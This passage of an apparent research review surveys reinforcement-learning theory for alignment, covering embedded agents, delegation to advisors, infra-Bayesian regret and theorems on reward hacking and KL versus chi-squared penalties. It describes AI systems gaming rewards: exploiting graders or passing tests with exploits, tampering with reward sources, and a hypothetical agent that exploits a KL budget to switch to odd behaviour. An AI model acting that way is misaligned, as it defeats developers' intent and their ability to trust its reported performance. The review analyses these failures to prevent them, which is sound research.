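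None of this evidence tests premise 2. Agents can attend to their graders long before their policy is optimal, and an optimal policy need not involve the grader if the grader is out of reach. To test convergence, researchers would have to follow one model through training, with an exploit available that earns more reward than honest work, and measure whether the model's use of the exploit rises towards 100%. To test premise 3 as well, they would then have to move the reward to something the model had never been trained to do, tell the model about the change, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

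## Theories of embedded agents that keep reinforcement learning's tools

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It might be able to cover its own camera, for example. In an MDP, the agent is outside the world and interacts with it only through states, actions and rewards. Several groups have tried to model embedded agents while changing the MDP as little as possible, so that they can still prove the kinds of theorems familiar to reinforcement learning researchers.

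### What embeddedness breaks

In an MDP, nothing can happen to the agent itself. The fruit-picking robot's table of values is not part of either patch, so no action can erase it. A real robot keeps its table on a chip that rain can destroy, and an AI system may be able to edit its own files or, as in the tampering argument, the source of its reward.

The environment in an MDP also responds only to the action taken, not to the policy that chose it. When the robot walks to the rich patch, the result is the same whether it always goes there or goes there one time in a hundred. This assumption fails whenever someone in the environment can predict the agent and acts on the prediction.

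Finally, the world has to be simple enough for the agent to learn. Methods that learn a model usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An exact model of the world would have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adds that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it.

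### Worlds that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) changes the MDP only by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as on the state and action. The resulting model, a Newcomblike decision process, is named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone fills a box with money only if they predict that the player will leave a second box alone.

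Their practical example is a self-driving car. If the car chose each morning at random between careful and assertive driving, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving would do better because it causes fewer accidents. But once drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and it loses much of the benefit of driving carefully.

The payoffs in their version of Newcomb's problem are consistent with this explanation. If the car drives assertively with probability $p$, assertive driving earns $10p$ on average and careful driving earns $10p + 5$.

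| Policy | Reward for driving assertively | Reward for driving carefully | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assertive | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half and half | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always careful | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Driving carefully is better than driving assertively by 5, whatever other drivers expect, yet the best policy is to always drive assertively. This cannot happen in an MDP, where an optimal policy never takes an action that is worse than another under that same policy.

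Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value, given that the agent follows that policy. Always driving carefully is ratifiable, because an agent with that policy earns 5 by driving carefully and would earn 0 by driving assertively. Always driving assertively isn't, because an agent with that policy earns 10 and would earn 15 by driving carefully. The term comes from a philosophical doctrine that a rational decision must still look best once one has made it.

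They prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit must be strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The agent is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of choosing an action with less than the highest estimated value goes to 0.
- If the policy converges, the value estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy.

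The proof is by contradiction. If the limiting policy took an action that was worse than another, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and a greedy agent would stop taking the worse action, so this policy could not be the limit.

Tabular Q-learning satisfies the second assumption if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its step sizes are suitable, and the environment's response changes continuously with the policy. In the classical convergence theorem, similar conditions on exploration and step sizes lead the agent to the optimal policy, but here they prevent it from converging to that policy. The car can converge only to careful driving, which earns half the maximum reward.

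An agent that explores only finitely often can do better by luck. Bell and colleagues show that the policy it converges to need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions the policy actually takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always driving assertively.

PPO and GRPO do not choose actions by comparing value estimates, and Bell and colleagues left policy gradients to future work. However, the derivation of the policy gradient suggests a similar problem, because it treats the reward for each action as fixed while the policy changes. The car's average reward is $5 + 5p$, so its slope in $p$ is $+5$. The standard estimator compares the two actions under the current policy, which gives a slope of $-5$ and makes the car more careful. It leaves out the policy's effect on other drivers, which adds $+10$ to the slope. This missing term is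 zero in language-model training with a fixed grader, but it would matter if users or competing systems adapted to the model while it was still learning.

### Learners that never settle

Some problems have only one ratifiable policy, and the learner cannot reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, another puzzle from philosophy, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. Death bases his prediction on the traveller's policy, so if the traveller stays with probability $p$, Death goes to Damascus with probability $p$. If surviving is worth 10, staying earns $10(1-p)$ on average and fleeing earns $10p$. These are equal only at $p = 0.5$, which is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the best one.

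An $\epsilon$-greedy learner, like DQN, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. As the share of random actions shrinks, the learner puts nearly all its probability on one city. Death then goes there, the estimate for that city falls below the estimate for the other, and the learner switches. This keeps repeating, so the learner's policy can never converge.

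A softmax learner can mix its actions, because it gives actions with nearly equal estimates nearly equal probabilities. Bell and colleagues built a three-action task, the Repellor Problem, in which the ability to mix isn't enough for convergence. The only ratifiable policy chooses each action a third of the time. Close to that policy, an action earns more the more often the agent chooses it, so any imbalance grows. Far from it, the reward for each action depends on how often the agent chooses the next one in a circle, so the best action keeps changing and the learner follows it around the circle. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose randomness falls to zero almost surely fails to converge here, if it explores infinitely often and uses the same step size for all three actions.

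Their experiments were simulations with one state and two or three actions. In a version of *Death in Damascus* where the best policy is to flee two-thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy within 5,000 steps as long as their randomness decreased slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent using the learner's own probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10, both kinds of learner kept cycling in all the runs shown. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither settles, but could not prove it.

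The theorem covers neural networks as well as tables, provided the networks' estimates become accurate when the policy converges. But Q-learning with a network is not guaranteed to produce accurate estimates, as the soft divergence on Atari showed, so the result for DQN is a prediction that someone would have to test.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that can be destroyed cannot try every action infinitely often. Vanessa Kosoy treats this as one of the main obstacles for her learning-theoretic agenda, a long-running alignment research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of agents. She judges learning algorithms by regret bounds, which limit how much reward an agent loses while learning. On this view, an agent has learned a fact when it acts as well as it could have if it had known the fact.

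*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a simple task to show why an ordinary bound is impossible. In the starting state, one action earns a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there. The other sends it to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. In a second version of the task, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which version it is in can find out only by risking the trap. Whatever algorithm it uses, it loses a large share of the available reward in at least one version.

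Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes so that a disaster in one does not affect the next. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter because they explore, which is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery.

Her remedy is to let the agent hand over a decision to an advisor, such as a human expert, and watch what the advisor does. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's habits. It works as follows:

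1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks that the advisor might take the same action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

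The agent learns something from each delegation because the hypotheses predict different actions by the advisor. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with only $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty, so it can't need to delegate forever.

The theorem assumes that the world is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The advisor must never take an action that reduces what is achievable in the long run, and in every state must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. If regret is scaled so that 1 is the largest possible loss, then for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

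$$\text{regret} \;<\; C\left[N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\tau+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\tau$ measures the cost of mistakes that can be repaired, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. As the agent looks further ahead, its regret goes to 0. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, so planning 10,000 times further ahead takes about ten times as many.

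The bound is vacuous except over very long horizons. With two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and $\tau = C = 1$, it falls below 1 only for horizons longer than about 55 million steps if there are ten hypotheses, and about 110 trillion if there are 100. The algorithm also requires the best policy for each hypothesis and has to go through the whole list of hypotheses at every step, which is impossible for a list long enough to describe a hospital.

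The assumption about the advisor is also demanding. The advisor's probability of entering a trap has to be exactly zero, so a surgeon who makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 operations doesn't satisfy it. A person who acts sensibly alone may also stop doing so when the agent is in charge. If the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand the design can't tell which next step is safe. Kosoy has acknowledged a version of this problem and suggested that the advisor keep a written record of its reasoning, which the agent would have to continue in the same style. The 2019 theorem doesn't include such a record.

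### Worlds outside the agent's hypotheses

Delegation does not help an agent whose hypotheses are all false. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this problem, and it allows a hypothesis to be deliberately incomplete. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over the outcomes of an action, where an ordinary hypothesis gives only one. Any distribution in the set may apply at each step, and which one applies can depend on what the agent did earlier.

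Suppose birds sometimes take fruit from the rich patch. The robot can't model birds, but its hypothesis might be that picking there succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. In the poor patch the probability is 0.5. The robot chooses the policy with the best worst case, which is to pick in the rich patch, and it can expect an average success rate of at least 0.6. The hypothesis is true however the birds behave, as long as the probability stays within that range.

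Appel and Kosoy define regret relative to the best worst case, so the robot has no regret if it averages 0.6, even if it could have averaged 0.9 with perfect knowledge of the birds. They chose this milder standard because in some tasks of this kind, regret relative to the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Their main result for tabular tasks concerns $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It assumes that the agent can see the state and that the rewards are scaled so that an episode is worth at most 1 in the worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most

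$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the bound becomes informative after about 400,000 episodes. An earlier bound by other researchers grows faster, as $T^{2/3}$, but depends less strongly on the number of states. With both bounds on the same reward scale, the new one is lower only after about $S^7A$ episodes, which is 40 million in this example.

Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. It treats the policy for a whole episode as a single decision, and before each episode it must solve an optimisation problem over all policies and hypotheses. It is an open question whether any algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ in polynomial time without seeing what nature chose.

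### Is regret the right standard?

Kosoy defends this approach by arguing that experiments alone can't show how an AI system will behave in a new domain or at a much larger scale. A proof reduces that uncertainty to the question of whether its assumptions hold, much as a proof in cryptography reduces the security of a protocol to a few stated conjectures. A theory can also help people who never calculate anything with it, just as understanding heat and entropy helps an engineer design better engines.

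Nobody trains the algorithms in these theorems, and a bound for an algorithm that loops over every hypothesis does not apply to a network trained with PPO or GRPO. Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning already approximates the kind of general learner she wants her theory to describe, but no theorem in the programme establishes this. She makes a more modest claim for her thesis on infra-Bayesian bandits, whose main significance she describes as a better understanding of regret bounds and more confidence that the approach is viable. On this view, the bounds matter more as steps in building a theory than for their constants.

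How promising this is depends on whether intelligence has a simple core. Kosoy argues that it probably does, because people evolved to survive in prehistoric environments and yet landed on the moon. This would be very surprising if the brain were a collection of tricks for prehistoric problems. A critic replied that the brain could instead contain many innovations, each helping a little across a fairly broad range of tasks. That would also explain the moon landing, but a theory of ideal learners would then capture much less of what makes real systems capable.

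Doubts about regret also come from within reinforcement learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field concentrates on environments and neglects agents, treats learning as the search for a solution after which learning can stop, and assumes that every goal can be expressed as a reward. Convergence theorems are a clear example of treating learning as a search that can stop, since they describe an endpoint. Abel and colleagues would rather study agents that keep adapting, and they ask whether regret and sample complexity still apply to such agents.

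Infra-Bayesian regret addresses only part of this concern, because it allows for a world that keeps changing but compares the agent with a fixed worst case. If the orchard changes so much that the only true hypothesis allows any probability of fruit from 0 to 1, the worst-case probability is 0, and a robot that does nothing has no regret. The weaker the assumptions about the world, the less the guarantee requires of the agent. To be useful, the theory needs hypotheses that are incomplete enough to be true but still guarantee a worthwhile outcome.

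Abel and colleagues' criticism of the first habit supports work on embedded agents. They point out that the field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent, and that this makes it hard to study embedded agency and the boundary between agent and environment. For example, Bell and colleagues' decision process changes the model of the environment but keeps ordinary Q-learning as the agent.

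### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Google, also changes the agent. It starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that co-author Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, and plans to maximise reward. It treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. The new agents instead hold beliefs about complete "universes" that include themselves, so they predict their own actions in the same way as everything else.

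This changes what an agent can infer from its own behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. But if an agent plays against a copy of itself and believes the copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ from cooperating and $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$ from defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating looks better whenever the probability of a matching choice exceeds about 71%.

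Causal decision theory rejects this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, while evidential decision theory accepts it because the agent's choice is evidence about what the copy will do. A value-based learner behaves as causal decision theory recommends. According to Bell and colleagues, when the opponent in a symmetric game follows the learner's own policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

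Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. The agents' predictions become accurate even if the world keeps changing, without the Markov or stationarity assumptions of ordinary reinforcement learning. However, these equilibria need not be cooperative. An agent that always defects may never get evidence that its copy would have cooperated if it had, just as the greedy fruit-picking robot never learned the value of walking.

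The theorem requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. This realizability condition is harder to satisfy here because the universe contains the agent. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation finishes. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The oracle allows a consistent definition of agents that predict each other perfectly, but nobody can build such an oracle. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the problem by using an incomplete hypothesis.

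They suggest that their agents are a good theoretical model of systems based on foundation models, since a language model also uses one network to predict both its own words and everyone else's. The comparison is reasonable for a model fresh from pretraining. But they also note that developers usually treat the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for model-free reinforcement learning. It is therefore an empirical question whether a trained model cooperates with its copies for evidential reasons. Researchers could test this by telling a model that it is playing against either a copy of itself or an unrelated system, and comparing how often it cooperates in each case before and after reinforcement learning.

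### What staying close to the theory has provided

The clearest benefit so far is shared proof tools. Appel and Kosoy's analysis extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and others developed for ordinary interactive learning. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent must give up when its data can't distinguish between models that recommend different actions. The extended version determines which classes of incomplete hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$. Kosoy's delegation algorithm adapts posterior sampling, an established method, and its proof uses an existing analysis of how much information each action provides. The *Learning theoretic agenda reading list* includes several mainstream papers on regret for the same reason. The infra-Bayesian work has in turn improved a bound that other researchers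 had derived for learning in games.

Some evidence suggests that the connection to reinforcement learning attracts scrutiny. Bell and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, so reviewers from outside alignment research examined their proofs. Meulemans and colleagues built on reflective oracles and embedded agency, which both came largely from alignment researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute also considers learning theory important for alignment, but its *Learning Theory* focuses on how training shapes generalisation, not on regret bounds for embedded agents. With more people paying attention, someone is more likely to find a mistake or a better assumption, but the existing assumptions may still not hold for trained networks.

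None of these theories has yet made a successful prediction about a large trained system. Bell and colleagues come closest, because their theorem concerns a kind of algorithm that people use and predicts a specific failure. To test it, researchers could train a DQN agent in a driving simulator where the other cars adapt to its average behaviour over time. If the theorem is a good guide to deep networks, the agent should gradually drive more carefully as the other cars learn to cut in, and end up slower than an agent with a fixed assertive policy.

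## Theorems about reward hacking and the training penalties they recommend

Some theorems about reward hacking recommend methods that a team training a language model could adopt, which theorems about embedded agents rarely do. Researchers who study reward hacking distinguish the proxy reward, which is measured during training, from the true reward, which represents what the developers want. They look for ways to raise the proxy reward without lowering the true reward, and much of their work concerns a penalty that developers already use.

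### The penalised objective and its best policy

In RLHF, developers usually maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the objective in Foster and colleagues' coverage analysis. This penalty limits the total change over a whole run, whereas a trust region limits each update.

The best policy is $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over all answers to the prompt. Rewriting the objective shows why:

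$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

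Suppose a model gives a correct answer to a medical question 99% of the time and a reassuring but wrong one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 2. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Wrong answers under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
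| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A strong penalty limits the damage here, but it would hold back a real improvement just as much, because it depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether it is good. If the 1% answer were the better one, $\beta=1$ would raise its probability only to 2.7%.

The formula also describes the optimum rather than what training finds. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods and GRPO optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective.

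### Which proxies cannot be hacked

Developers would not need a penalty if they could find a proxy reward that was safe to maximise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a true reward of 1 for each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose which set of rooms to clean, but hackable if it can also choose at random. For example, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

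Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. If all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the two rewards weight behaviour differently, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if only nearly optimal policies are considered. However, for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

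Almost every realistic proxy is therefore hackable, so the definition is useless for choosing between proxies. It is also little help in predicting how much harm a proxy will do. For example, a robot that fully optimised the attic-and-bedroom proxy would earn at least 2 of the 3 available points. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. They conclude that developers must restrict the possible policies, limit optimisation, or give up optimising rewards altogether.

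### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when optimisation should stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

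Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn to follow that face. The proxy reward still rises, but the true reward may fall.

Suppose the developers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta=30°$. If the training path is at 70° to the proxy, it could be at 100° to the true reward, which would then be falling. The developers should therefore stop when the path's angle to the proxy exceeds 60°, which is when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below half ($\sin\theta$) of its maximum rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case true reward for training paths with steadily diminishing returns.

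Stopping can also give up reward. In the same example, the angle between the path and the true reward could be only 40°. Continuing would then gain 0.77 per unit of distance, whereas in the worst case it would lose 0.17.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on small tabular tasks, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random MDPs with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. As they acknowledge, this loss is worth accepting only if a fall would be very harmful.

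The experiments used value iteration and no neural networks. Applying the rule to a language model would require estimates of visit frequencies over an enormous number of texts, as well as an upper limit on $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements of the true reward. But a team with enough of these judgements could stop training when the judged reward started to fall, without using the rule.

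### Why chi-squared instead of KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical definition of reward hacking. A reasonable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocked a motorway on-ramp, so other traffic moved faster but the cars on the ramp were stuck.

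Their theorem uses the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence. If $\mu_\pi$ is the share of time a policy spends on each state and action, then

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}-1\right]$$

Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards, then

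$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The theorem holds for every policy that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes. It doesn't require training to converge, which makes it unusually relevant to neural networks.

Suppose a coding model writes honest solutions that pass the tests 8% of the time, exploits that also pass them 2% of the time, and failing programs otherwise. The proxy rewards any program that passes and the true reward counts only honest solutions, so $\rho$ is 0.88. Two trained models could both pass every test:

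| Trained model | KL | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in honest solutions | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% honest, 20% exploits | 2.3 | 9 | at least +49 points | +72 points |
| Only exploits | 3.9 | 49 | no worse than −8.1 points | −8 points |

Unlike the trust-region bounds, this bound can guarantee a large improvement, and it is nearly exact in the bad case. A developer needs to know $\rho$ to use it, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

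The theorem recommends two changes to the usual penalty. The first is to replace KL with $\chi^2$, which rises much faster as a behaviour becomes more unusual for the base policy. The second is to compare how often the trained and base policies reach each state, instead of only their action probabilities. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities but eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. The second change makes no difference for a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt.

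Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties with PPO in five environments. The table shows median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
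| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$, action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| $\chi^2$, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Penalising changes in the states visited clearly helped with glucose control, where penalties on action probabilities gave no improvement over the base policy. Choosing $\chi^2$ over KL usually mattered less, and in the pandemic simulation a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. In the RLHF test, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, both penalties were far better than none, and $\chi^2$ beat KL by 0.13. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this difference is weak evidence for changing the industry's standard penalty.

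Developers without access to the true reward couldn't choose the best penalty strength this way, so it helps that $\chi^2$ penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths. A second network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, only estimated the divergence over states, so the theorem does not guarantee the reported scores. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), builds on the same definition.

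In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) used coverage theory to arrive at the same divergence. They studied training on a fixed set of human preferences, where a model may drift towards answers that the data barely cover. Their coverage measure, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the trained model's answers, equals $1+\chi^2$.

χPO changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO solves the closed-form optimum for the reward, which must equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant, so developers can fit the language model to preferences without a separate reward model. χPO replaces the logarithm with the ratio plus its logarithm. With $\beta=0.1$, making an answer 1,000 times as likely as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ implies a reward advantage of 0.69 in DPO and about 100 in χPO. A small error in the estimated reward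 can therefore greatly increase an answer's probability with DPO but not with χPO.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers the policy χPO is compared against. For standard methods, the amount can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The guarantee applies to the exact optimum of χPO's objective, which training a large network may not reach. Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on one summarisation task, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical.

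### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. With probability $10/t$, a policy could write an answer whose error exceeds $t$, and otherwise copy the base model. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 10 or more whatever $t$ is, but its answers would be no more useful than the base model's.

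| $t$ | Share of such answers | KL, heavy tail ($1/t^3$) | KL, light tail ($e^{-t}$) | $\chi^2$, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 100 million |

With a heavy tail, the policy can exploit rarer and larger errors until the KL penalty almost disappears. The closed-form optimum doesn't exist, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. A $\chi^2$ penalty would prevent this, because the average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, provided the standard deviation is finite. This is a better argument for $\chi^2$ than the small difference in the RLHF experiment.

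Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are independent. They also point out that the bad policies in the first theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them.

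Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, as did Pythia's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on 30,000 random texts were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Writing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

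There is therefore no good evidence that the heavy-tail theorem describes existing reward models, although sampling can miss very rare errors. The theorem can't apply to a checker that gives only 0 or 1. But light tails don't make a reward model safe, because earlier experiments by other researchers found that optimising a learned reward eventually reduced quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on the true reward, whereas their positive theorem assumes they don't.

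### When the reference model is an imitator

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, which only approximates the behavior of the people whose text it was trained on. Suppose people never take some harmful action but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that matches the reference model, and so takes the action 0.1% of the time, has a KL divergence of 0 from the reference model but an infinite KL divergence from the people's behavior.

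*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a capable agent could exploit this. The reference model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any simple event that has never happened, there is one explanation under which people carry on as usual after it, and another under which they start maximising the agent's reward. Both fit all past data equally well, and the second needs only a slightly longer program.

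The predictor therefore can't assign the second explanation a negligible probability. If the second explanation's program is 30 bits longer, an agent can wait for the event and then switch to a nearly optimal policy with a total KL divergence of about 21 nats, however long it follows the new policy. More human data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The theorem shows that such policies exist for a predictor that nobody can build, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

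In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the language model Mixtral played a student and also served as the reference model for an agent playing a teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. It used much of its budget to establish the silence, and continuing it then added little KL divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations in 88.7% of comparisons with this agent, and in 84.7% of comparisons with agents that had a budget of 10 nats.

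This supports the claim that a small KL budget can allow a lasting switch to simple, strange behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The clearest lesson for practitioners is to measure total KL over the whole episode, because a per-token figure can make the limit sound tighter than it is. Twenty nats spread over 256 tokens, for example, is less than 0.08 nats per token.

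Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the people it imitates. If the correct model is among them, an action that people never take gets a probability of 0. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. They prove that limiting KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting it from the people, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a language model, so they could not test it.

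### What published recipes do

Published recipes mostly use either a KL penalty or no penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) calls KL regularisation the standard defence against over-optimisation, yet its main baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, covers both DAPO and methods that keep a KL term. *Logic-RL* (2025) penalises divergence from its fine-tuned starting model, and *Scaling Up RL* keeps a KL penalty to limit instability and loss of variety. None of these published recipes replaces KL with the $\chi^2$ penalty or the pessimistic imitator.

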